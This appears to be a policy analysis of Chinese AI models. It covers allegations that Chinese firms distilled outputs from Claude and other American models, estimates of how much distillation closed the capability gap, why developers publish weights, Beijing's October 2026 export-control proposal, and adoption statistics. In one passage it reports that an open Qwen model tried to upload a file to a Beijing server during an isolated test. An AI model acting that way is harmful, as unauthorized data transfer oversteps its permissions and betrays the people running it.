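In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million and concentrated on coding, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. That leaves about 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. In an estimate cited by CNAS, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute puts the 16 million exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens. This is far more than the 4 billion needed to distil R1, but only 1% to 3% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

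In September, Anthropic made a much larger accusation, that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. 80,000 Hours reports that, by Anthropic's account, Alibaba alone exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic also named Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as those in Lambert's estimate, they would total 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, enough to be a substantial part of a pre-training dataset. That would ease a shortage of good text but not of chips, since Alibaba would still have to do the pre-training.

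OpenAI said it had disrupted an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of its models, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* quotes OpenAI describing recent campaigns as combining synthetic data, data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. Google documented a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but didn't explicitly say who was behind it. The American companies say the collectors evaded limits on who may use their models.

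Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. As VOA reports it, this denial doesn't address whether Moonshot collected outputs from American models. China's government has rejected the American charge that Chinese developers distil "aggressively and maliciously", according to ServerNews. Its embassy also denied the accusations against Moonshot, both about distillation and about restricted chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several other leading Chinese developers also dispute that their progress came from distillation.

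Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) instead calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. That is true, but American developers mostly distil their own models or ones whose licences allow it, and OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit rivals from training on their outputs. Permission matters a great deal legally, but it does not affect how much distillation improved a developer's model.

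### What outsiders can check

Only the American companies have the account records, so outsiders have to take the message counts and the names largely on trust. The companies also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal, and argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier through distillation and loopholes in the export controls.

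Other evidence makes it likely that the practice is common. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though this could be accidental, since the web is full of chatbot-written text that any developer may collect. Statements from inside China are stronger evidence. CNAS cites an interview in which Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other developers' models, which suggests that some people there were tempted to do it.

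Evidence that a company collected data doesn't show how much the data helped. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judged the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February to be "very mixed", and added that nobody knows how much other use went undetected. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the Chinese developers' base models nor their data, and that the test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

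The models' strengths and weaknesses don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on tests of abstract reasoning, perhaps because coding and science are easier to distil. But CNAS notes that a developer with few resources would also focus on skills that customers pay for.

The America First Policy Institute argues that Chinese models' steady lag of a few months behind US models fits a cycle of copying and release better than it fits independent innovation. However, a steady disadvantage in compute would also produce a steady lag. Epoch AI suspects that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, and that this has kept the capability gap about the same too.

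### Dividing up the gap

The think tank IFP has made the most specific estimate of how much distillation contributes, and ChinaTalk describes its method. IFP starts from its 16-to-1 ratio of American to Chinese compute, which counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on the historical relationship between compute and capability, that advantage should give the US a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about 6.5 months, and IFP estimates that distillation accounts for the other 6.5 months.

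If the lead grows by the same amount each time the compute ratio doubles, as is usual for this kind of relationship, each doubling adds 3.25 months, because a ratio of 16 is four doublings. Recovering 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as much compute. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' remark that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

This result is sensitive to the compute ratio. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 8 would predict a lead of 9.75 months, leaving only 3.25 months to attribute to distillation. A ratio of 32 would leave 9.75 months to attribute to distillation. An error of that size is possible because China's total stock of chips is uncertain, and so is the share used for training.

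The observed lag is uncertain too. Epoch AI finds that it has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. A lag of 8.5 months instead of 6.5 would reduce the unexplained part to 4.5 months.

According to ChinaTalk, IFP calibrated its estimate against evidence such as the R1 experiments, rather than simply attributing to distillation everything that compute doesn't explain. That evidence is weak support for a general figure, since Epoch AI found that distilling R1 saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA but orders of magnitude more on MATH. An estimate that accounts for the whole gap also attributes none of it to talented researchers, published research or better methods.

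These other factors may partly cancel out, since developers in both countries can read the same papers and American developers are also improving their methods. But a developer that is behind has an advantage even if it never distils anything, because it can learn from others which approaches work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to exploration, and a follower can skip some of that.

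Suppose an American company has 160 units of compute and uses 16 for its final run, while a Chinese company has 10 units and can use 3 for its final run because it has learned what works from others and needs fewer experiments. The American company has 16 times as much total compute, but its final run uses only about five times as much. Learning what works would then explain most of the catching up that IFP's estimate attributes to distillation. The real savings are probably smaller, since Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and doubts that borrowed ideas could offset a tenfold difference in compute.

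ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months in total from following American ones. Besides distilling American models, they can buy specialised datasets and training environments for much less than American companies paid months earlier. The gains from buying later also depend on American progress, but blocking distillation wouldn't remove them.

Other estimates are compatible with IFP's but do not confirm it. Epoch AI's "several-fold" saving is consistent with a factor of four, but Epoch also relied partly on the R1 experiments. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Chan (2026) told Congress that the distillation campaigns were serious but did "not fully explain" Chinese progress. He pointed to Chinese methods that American researchers recognise as real innovations, and listed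 efficient models, smuggled chips and overseas compute alongside distillation as likely reasons why Chinese developers trail so closely. 6.5 months is therefore better treated as a high estimate for distillation alone than as a central one, unless the American advantage in compute exceeds 16-fold.

### Copying as a response to scarcity

If distillation explains much of the models' performance, the chip shortage encouraged Chinese developers to copy as well as to economise. Outsiders can easily confuse the two, because both produce a better model for the same amount of the developer's own compute. Distillation also uses American compute, since the American company's chips generate the training data. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data led some developers to distil from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure.

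Labs also have reasons to distil other than the chip controls. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent startups do it because they lack data, while large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. That was reasonable when Anthropic had accused only startups, but the later accusation against Alibaba, which has plenty of data, counts against it. Zyphra's post explains that the company distils too, because hiring human experts to write training examples is slower and far more expensive. Any developer behind the frontier would want to save that money, whatever chips it could buy.

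A capability can pass from a closed American model into a Chinese model through its training data, and then become available to anyone who downloads the Chinese model's weights. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western developers lawfully learning from Chinese open models what they are not allowed to learn directly from Claude or GPT. Other Chinese developers can also learn from these models, so one company's distillation can benefit many others.

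By selling access to their own models, American companies supply some of the capabilities that Chinese open models spread. They can refuse dangerous requests, but selling a good coding assistant inevitably reveals how it codes. ChinaTalk notes that Alibaba and MiniMax concentrated on coding, and that writing software to break into computers uses the same skill. A model distilled from Claude may acquire that skill without the safeguards, and Anthropic complains that Chinese developers have released near-frontier models with no protection against misuse.

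Distillation can shorten the time before a capability developed in a closed American model becomes freely available, but it can't make an open model the first to have that capability. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang Yiming gave this limit as a reason for his ban at ByteDance, saying that distilling Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let the company surpass it.

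## Why the developers publish their weights

Chip scarcity would not explain why Chinese developers give away their models' weights, even if it had caused all of their efficiency. A developer with lower costs than its rivals can keep the weights and sell access at a higher profit. Frontier open-weight models are also still expensive to train. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, cites an estimate of about $200 million for training one in 2026.

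Publishing a model's weights makes business sense if the developer gains more from it than it loses in sales. Once anyone can download the weights, other companies can host the model and charge less than the developer does. A chip shortage could make publishing more attractive by reducing the sales a developer would lose, or by making outside help with research more valuable. Commentators also propose several reasons for publishing that would apply even if Chinese developers had enough chips.

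### Too few chips to serve the world

Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that a mass-market AI service uses ten to a hundred times as many chips to serve its model as to train it. Some commentators therefore argue that Chinese developers publish their weights because export controls leave them too few chips to serve foreign users, so they let companies elsewhere do it.

A chip shortage reduces the sales a developer loses by publishing its weights. Suppose its chips can handle 100 units of demand, but customers want 150 at its current price. If it publishes the weights and 40 units of demand move to other hosts, 110 remain and it still sells 100. With enough chips to serve all 150, it would have lost 40 units of sales. The advantage shrinks if the other hosts drive down the price.

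Some developers have been short of capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after it launched Kimi K3, and Z.ai was reportedly restricting use of its models in January 2026, according to *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) from Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models. But neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot behaved quite as the argument predicts. DeepSeek published R1's weights before the surge of users that overwhelmed its service, so the surge can't have been why, although the company may have known that it couldn't serve a large audience. Moonshot at first sold K3 only through its own app and its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the model. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* observed that this turned interest into customers. Moonshot didn't publish the weights until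 around the end of July, whereas a company that mainly wanted to take the load off its servers would have published them at once.

A chip shortage also doesn't explain why the weights are free, because a developer with too few chips could license its weights to a foreign cloud company for a fee, as closed developers do. Hugging Face reports that after R1, Apache 2.0 became close to the default licence for Chinese open models. Like the MIT licence that DeepSeek chose for R1, it lets other companies host a model without paying, so the developer earns nothing from the customers it can't serve. Alibaba used its own commercial licence when it published its largest model in August 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. A custom licence can require large hosts to pay, but unfamiliar terms discourage companies from adopting the model.

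Kotasthane and colleagues call the whole argument a myth, partly because, they say, Chinese cloud providers have more inference capacity than they can use. But they give no chip counts, and they also report that these providers face pressure to raise prices, which would be odd if they had excess capacity. Any spare capacity in July 2026 evidently didn't help Moonshot, which was turning customers away.

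### Sharing the cost of research

Developers can also save compute by learning from each other's models. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argues that Chinese developers avoid duplicating work by building on each other's releases, while closed American developers each do the same work separately. The investor Kai-Fu Lee compares the Chinese companies to a study group. He says they share because they "cannot win on a closed-source basis", as quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues.

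The models have a lot in common, but developers could have learned the shared designs from published papers without anyone's weights. Moonshot's K2 used DeepSeek's compressed attention. Wallstreetcn reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 mixes fixed-size summaries with full attention in almost the same proportion as K3, using a closely related method.

Each company also has an incentive to use others' releases without publishing its own. ByteDance can learn from DeepSeek's releases as easily as Moonshot can, even though it keeps its own best models closed. Sharing benefits Chinese developers as a group, but that doesn't explain why any one of them publishes. To have that reason to publish, a company would have to expect others to reciprocate or to improve its model.

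Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in August 2025 that publishing weights does not help make the base model better, though it can help find customers who build products on it, such as a startup that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of K2. But Jin and colleagues found that, for some open models, the best versions modified by outsiders repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size. The gains shrank as models grew, so a developer gets the least help with its flagship, which uses the most compute.

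### Reputation and recruitment

Liang Wenfeng's stated reasons for keeping DeepSeek open have little to do with chips. In a 2024 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, he said that "moats created by closed source are temporary" and that secrecy had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He described open source as more cultural than commercial, and said contributing to it earns respect. He also said DeepSeek wanted to reach the technical frontier and help the wider ecosystem develop, rather than make a quick profit. Liang complained about the chip bans that year, but he did not give them as a reason for publishing.

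Respect helps a company compete for researchers, since many of them want other people to see and use their work. How much it helps DeepSeek hire is hard to measure. As a founder, Liang has reason to prefer a high-minded explanation to a commercial one, but his account fits DeepSeek's finances. High-Flyer's profits paid for the research, so DeepSeek could afford to forgo sales. That may change now that DeepSeek has sought money from outside investors, who will presumably want a return.

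### Foreign customers and cloud sales

Many foreign companies are reluctant to send their data to a service in China. If the weights are public, these companies can run the model on their own machines or use a host they trust. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) notes that Z.ai offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says openness has won Chinese developers trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition, but has reduced their revenue.

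Publishing the weights doesn't remove all suspicion. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. But distrust gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their weights regardless of how many chips they have.

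Another reason Alibaba publishes its weights is that it sells computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source increases demand for AI, and therefore for the chips that train and run it. In 2026 he contrasted companies like Alibaba and Google, which own data centres as well as models, with companies that only develop models and struggle to make money from open source. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and its AI-related revenue at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models, but don't show how much. Customers can rent Alibaba's chips to run other models, or run Qwen on someone else's cloud.

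A chip shortage makes this strategy less profitable, because Alibaba can't earn money from the extra demand without chips to rent out. If cloud sales are Alibaba's main reason for publishing its weights, the controls should make it less open.

### Low prices at home

Kotasthane and colleagues argue that Chinese developers lose little revenue by giving models away, because state support has produced too many competitors and they are in a price war. Provincial governments pay 20% to 50% of the cloud costs of training some models, and state-dominated banks supply cheap capital. By early 2026, companies had registered 820 large language models with China's internet regulator. Kotasthane and colleagues add that free models also hurt American rivals by limiting what those companies can charge.

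Moonshot changed its position on publishing weights as this market developed. In March 2024, when its models were still closed, Yang said that publishing the weights of a leading model would very likely be irrational. He thought laggards might do it, because their models had no value otherwise. Moonshot published K2 in July 2025. The next month, an interviewer asked Yang whether belief or market tactics had motivated the decision, and he said a mix of both.

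Yang's 2024 remark suggests that scarcity could cause openness indirectly. If the controls keep Chinese developers behind, and developers who are behind gain more from publishing, then the controls encourage open release even if no company publishes to save chips. This is probably the strongest version of the third link in the claim. But a company can also be behind because it started late or has less money, and it has less reason to publish as it catches up.

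### State policy

China's government favoured open development well before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace its support to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015. The 14th Five-Year Plan made open source part of national digital strategy, and the "AI Plus" policy of 2025 called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged the world to encourage open source, at the conference where he announced a 29-country body for AI cooperation.

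American pressure may still have influenced this policy, which aims partly to make China less dependent on foreign technology. Jin and colleagues give the example of Huawei, which built an open operating system after losing access to parts of Google's Android. They argue that openness became more valuable as access to American technology became less certain. Their evidence is that the two trends coincide, which doesn't show that one caused the other. They also note that the United States had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls tightened.

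Government encouragement doesn't make a company publish its weights. Baidu and ByteDance kept their best models closed for years under the same policies as other developers. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think that officials embraced open models after seeing how the world received R1. Meinhardt and colleagues, in the brief from Stanford's AI institute, conclude that government support was a substantial but not the only cause of the open models' success, and warn that this support may not continue. They also find that companies are trying various ways to make money from open models, none of which has proved itself over the long term.

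Official Chinese writing tends to present openness as a way to win users, not as a remedy for scarce chips. A 2025 article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences drew two separate lessons from DeepSeek: make up for hardware with software, and acquire users through open source. Ngor Luong, in a 2026 staff paper for a US congressional commission, called the strategy a coherent doctrine and "not a second-best adaptation to semiconductor export controls".

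### Comparing developers by compute and openness

Kotasthane and colleagues say that the Chinese companies with the most compute publish the most, since Alibaba has the most compute and releases the most open models. If a shortage of chips led companies to publish, we would expect the reverse. However, Alibaba mostly withheld the weights of its largest models. According to Wallstreetcn, Qwen has long had two product lines, one with open weights and a larger "Max" line that customers could use only through Alibaba's services. The table therefore covers each developer's most capable models as well as its total output.

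| Developer | Compute | Under US chip controls? | Are the weights open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Limited | Yes | Yes, including its best models |
| Moonshot | Limited, much of it rented abroad | Yes | Not in early 2024; yes since July 2025 |
| Alibaba | Large | Yes | Many smaller models; of the Max line, only Qwen3.8-Max |
| ByteDance | Large | Yes | A few models, but not its best |
| Tencent | Large | Yes | Some models |
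| Baidu before June 2025 | Large | Yes | Not its flagships |
| Baidu since June 2025 | Large | Yes | Some flagships |
| Meta | Very large | No | Yes, for the Llama models |
| Mistral | Small by American standards | No | Many models |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Very large | No | Not their best models |

Within China, the startups with limited compute now publish their best models, while the big technology companies hold some or all of theirs back. This roughly fits the scarcity argument and weakens the rebuttal by Kotasthane and colleagues. But the big companies can also sell closed models to their cloud customers and through their popular apps. A startup without those customers and apps has more to gain from the attention that a free model attracts. Because the companies with more compute also have more customers, this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

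Moonshot and Baidu kept their flagship models closed for more than two and a half years after the first export controls, then began publishing them in the summer of 2025. A few months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a strong reasoning model, for free. Competition from DeepSeek explains this timing better than the chip shortage, which had already lasted for years. The shortage may also have contributed, since it worsened in April 2025, when the United States began requiring export licences for the H20 chip.

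Meta and Mistral published their weights without facing any chip controls, so developers can have enough reason to publish even without such controls. ByteDance kept its best models closed although it faced the controls. The controls could still have been the deciding factor for some companies, most plausibly startups that had neither the chips nor the customers to profit from a closed model.

### Closed flagships in 2026

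In 2026, Chinese developers published the weights of some models and withheld those of others. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai released GLM-5-Turbo without weights, but published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

Alibaba became more open that summer. In July, soon after K3 appeared, it previewed Qwen3.8 and promised to publish the weights. The Decoder thought Alibaba was probably trying in part to disrupt K3's momentum, since Moonshot was selling access to K3 but had not yet released its weights. Moonshot had a lot to lose, with annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June and plans to list its shares. Alibaba published the Qwen3.8 weights on 13 August, about two weeks after Moonshot published K3's. In August 2026,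 The Decoder described Qwen3.8 as the first model in the Max line with public weights. If The Decoder is right about Alibaba's motive, a company with plenty of compute published its largest model partly to take sales from a company with less.

Three months later, Alibaba again withheld the weights of a new model. Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November, has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as its open predecessor. Stan gives the price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba said it would soon make smaller versions available, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

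Alibaba was about to lose access to chips when it did this. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Alibaba and Moonshot depend more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. The American licence requirement for renting such chips took effect three days after the launch. If scarcity pushes companies to publish their weights, Alibaba should have become more open, but it became less open.

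One decision is weak evidence, especially as Alibaba doesn't appear to have explained it. The company may simply have thought the model was good enough to sell. Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at coding, though its published results include a test on which the model did much worse than Kimi K3.1. By Yang's reasoning in 2024, a developer that believes it has caught up should stop publishing its best work.

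Security may also have played a part. Alibaba removed training data that would have made Qwen4-Max better at attacking computer systems. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot made similar cuts for their latest models. They connect these changes to a Chinese government proposal from the month before.

### Beijing's October 2026 proposal

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies whose export the draft would ban and 17 that would need a licence. For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of any model that meets one of these conditions:

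- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

The compute threshold matches the one in the American AI Diffusion Rule. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs so far used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size threshold, but a developer could stay under it by building a smaller model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

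The draft would restrict open release much less than its thresholds suggest. The commerce ministry says in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that technology developers have already made public would be exempt, and that new open releases would qualify for automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that selling access through an API would not count as an export. The proposed bans cover narrower technologies, such as AI that writes malicious code for attacking sensitive systems.

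These exemptions were only proposals, but a requirement to register covered exports in advance took effect immediately. It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as a covered export. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

The draft rules give developers conflicting incentives. Because the exemption covers whatever is already public, ChinaTalk sees a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. After that, a developer that serves a closed model from China would need no licence, while one that publishes a model above the thresholds would need at least an automatic one. The difference is small as long as approval is automatic, but officials could later refuse some applications. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that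 it can stop the release of open models, but is not doing so.

The proposal came sooner than some observers expected. In August 2026, Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted that China would begin to restrict its open models around late 2028, once a few large companies dominated the domestic market and foreign developers depended on Chinese cloud services. They expected delayed releases or licences for the most capable models, not a complete ban. If Beijing does restrict open models, Chinese developers could become less open even while their chips remain as scarce as ever.

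## How widely the models are used, and who can run them

People around the world use Chinese open-weight models more than those from any other country, so the fourth link in the claim largely holds. But most of the models they download are small. The largest ones need a server or cluster that few people have, so most people who use them depend on a company to host them, often on American chips.

### Shares by measure

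The Chinese models look more dominant by some measures than by others. The table's figures for downloads and modified versions come from Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026), which follows about 1,500 of the main open language models. The figures for OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account, come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The figures for scientific papers come from Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

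| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of open models from Hugging Face | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| New modified versions of open models | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter | Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | At least 9% |
| Papers that use a single family of models | January to June 2026 | About 27% | About 66% |

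The last two rows include closed models, which partly explains why American models do so much better in scientific papers. American models do badly on OpenRouter even with closed models included, mostly because of who uses it and what they use it for.

### Downloads and modified versions

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. The count can be too high because, as Lambert and Brand explain, automated software tests and bots can request the same model repeatedly. It can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and then serve any number of customers from its own copy.

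Download counts can greatly overstate how many copies of a model are running. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* reported 968,000 downloads of Kimi K3 about a week after Moonshot released the weights. If each download had produced a working copy on 32 H100s, a common way to run K3 on that generation of chips, the copies would have needed 31 million H100s, which is more than all the AI computing power sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025.

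Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of downloads. In May 2026, the ten most popular models with one to five billion weights had about 844 million downloads in total, compared with 119 million for the ten most popular with over 250 billion. Alibaba leads overall because it publishes so many small Qwen models. In February 2026, six of them had as many downloads as all the models from Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

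Chinese developers also lead among the very largest models, with about 79% of the downloads in that top ten. They don't lead among models with 100 to 250 billion weights, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as the next most downloaded model.

Download shares also depend on which models are counted. An analysis from Stanford's AI institute, summarised in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, gave Chinese developers only 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers 15.8%. The other two-thirds went to models from other developers. Lambert and Brand, by contrast, leave out image generators and many specialised models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), another study of the site, uses Hugging Face's internal records to remove repeat downloads and warns that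 the public counts are less precise.

Modified versions are better evidence of use, because somebody has to adapt a model and publish the result. Lambert and Brand count only those with more than five downloads and exclude copies that people merely repackaged to run on home computers. But their count gives a student's experiment the same weight as a commercial product, and it misses models that companies adapt privately. Qwen accounts for 69% of the new versions, so the Chinese lead on this measure comes almost entirely from one company.

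### OpenRouter and its customers

In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, 29 times as many as in a similar week a year earlier. Six of the top nine models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion. Models outside the top nine handled the remaining 80 trillion, so the table gives only minimum shares. One DeepSeek model processed nearly a third of all the tokens.

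These figures leave out most of the ways people use AI. Yicai Global notes that they exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. They don't count someone who uses ChatGPT in a browser, for example.

OpenRouter also makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so it presumably attracts developers who care about price. One of its employees said Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the alternatives, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Customers can afford more tokens when prices are low. If the Chinese models in the top nine cost 90% less per token than the American ones, their 111 trillion tokens would bring in less money than the American models' 19 trillion. At a 60% discount, they would bring in more than twice as much.

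Token counts also depend on the kind of work. Agents, programs that use a model to carry out many steps in a row, use far more tokens than a person asking questions. ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* reported in February 2026 that, according to OpenRouter's chief operating officer, American companies' agents use Chinese open models disproportionately. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes companies giving routine coding, summarising and customer service to cheap models and keeping expensive ones for their hardest problems. Token counts give most weight to the routine work.

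Price may not be the whole explanation. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, in the state-run Global Times, reports that DeepSeek raised the prices of its latest flagship models in August 2026, and that its V4.1 Flash model processed 60% more tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October than in the week before. The article quotes an analyst who takes this as evidence that foreign customers value the models' quality. But Flash is DeepSeek's cheaper line, so customers may have moved to it to avoid the higher prices.

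Chinese models averaged 11% of traffic in 2025 on OpenRouter, whose users are price-conscious developers, and have had over 30% every week since early February 2026. The 61% share that ITC.ua reported in February overstates the shift because it covers only the ten most popular models. The Chinese models among those ten had about 44% of all OpenRouter tokens.

### Forks, papers and patents

Jin and colleagues counted how many developers forked, or copied, the GitHub repositories of the main open models. Chinese and American developers forked new models' repositories at similar rates just after release, but the American numbers levelled off sooner. A fork copies code and documents but not the weights, so a developer can fork a repository without running the model. The researchers also guessed each developer's country from the time of day, which is unreliable.

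Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers mention Chinese open models in scientific papers at broadly comparable rates. They counted mentions in titles and abstracts, so a paper that criticises DeepSeek counts the same as one that relies on it. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million articles and trained classifiers to distinguish use from mention, with about 89% accuracy. He also removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. That left 157,446 papers that used language models as research tools or studied them.

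Among 2026 papers that used one family of models, Dunivin found that 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. These shares are adjusted for differences such as research field. Because Dunivin measured use directly, his result is better evidence about adoption than the similar rates of mention.

Researchers everywhere are more likely to test Chinese models alongside others than to rely on one alone. Qwen appeared in 62% of the 2026 papers that used several model families, nearly as often as OpenAI's GPT models. Among papers that used only one family, 22% used Qwen and 44% used GPT. Only 0.1% used Moonshot's Kimi, perhaps because few research groups can run a model that large.

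In American patents and applications, by contrast, Jin and colleagues found many references to ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, but almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek. They argue that this understates commercial use, because lawyers review patents and companies may prefer not to disclose that they rely on Chinese technology. Researchers at American companies do mention Chinese models in their papers. Timing is probably another reason, because the US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing. An application filed just after R1 came out in January 2025 would usually have stayed secret until mid-2026.

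### Companies and governments

The best-documented commercial users are American. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions of dollars. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that among startups that build on open models, about 80% use Chinese ones. Manus, an agent company that Meta moved to acquire, also ran on Chinese open models.

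Singapore's national AI programme is building its main model on Qwen. Huawei markets cloud services with DeepSeek to African customers, but this doesn't show that they use it. These examples from several regions aren't enough to reliably estimate the models' share of use in any of them.

### What it takes to run the weights

Anyone with a fast connection and a large enough disk can obtain the weights. To run a model at a useful speed, though, a computer needs to hold all of them in fast memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up

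1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB.

A server with eight 80 GB chips, such as H100s, has 640 GB of memory. That leaves 140 GB for the serving software and the key-value cache, the model's stored record of each text it is working on. A cache like V3's takes 9 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, so the server can handle at most 15 such texts at once, and only if the chips divide the cache efficiently.

Storing weights at 4 bits usually does little harm to a large model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, reports that storing its 375-billion-weight model at 4 bits lowered the average score on three tests by 0.74 points. The two smallest models in the family, with 3.7 billion and 0.9 billion weights, lost 6.9 and 5.3 points in a common 4-bit format. People other than a model's developers often compress it and share the result. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used public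 4-bit copies of both DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-weight Kimi K2 because the originals wouldn't fit in the memory of the researchers' chips.

K3 is too big for such a server. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1,400 GB at exactly 4 bits each, but the files total 1,561 GB, according to the cloud company Spheron. That is about 25 GB more than eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can hold. K3 does fit on eight B300s, which have 2,304 GB in total, though *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for serving models, says it "can barely fit". The table shows how memory requirements grow with model size.

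| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.3 GB | A phone |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 16 GB | A gaming card with 24 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB | Two 80 GB chips |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 336 GB | Five 80 GB chips, in practice a server of eight |
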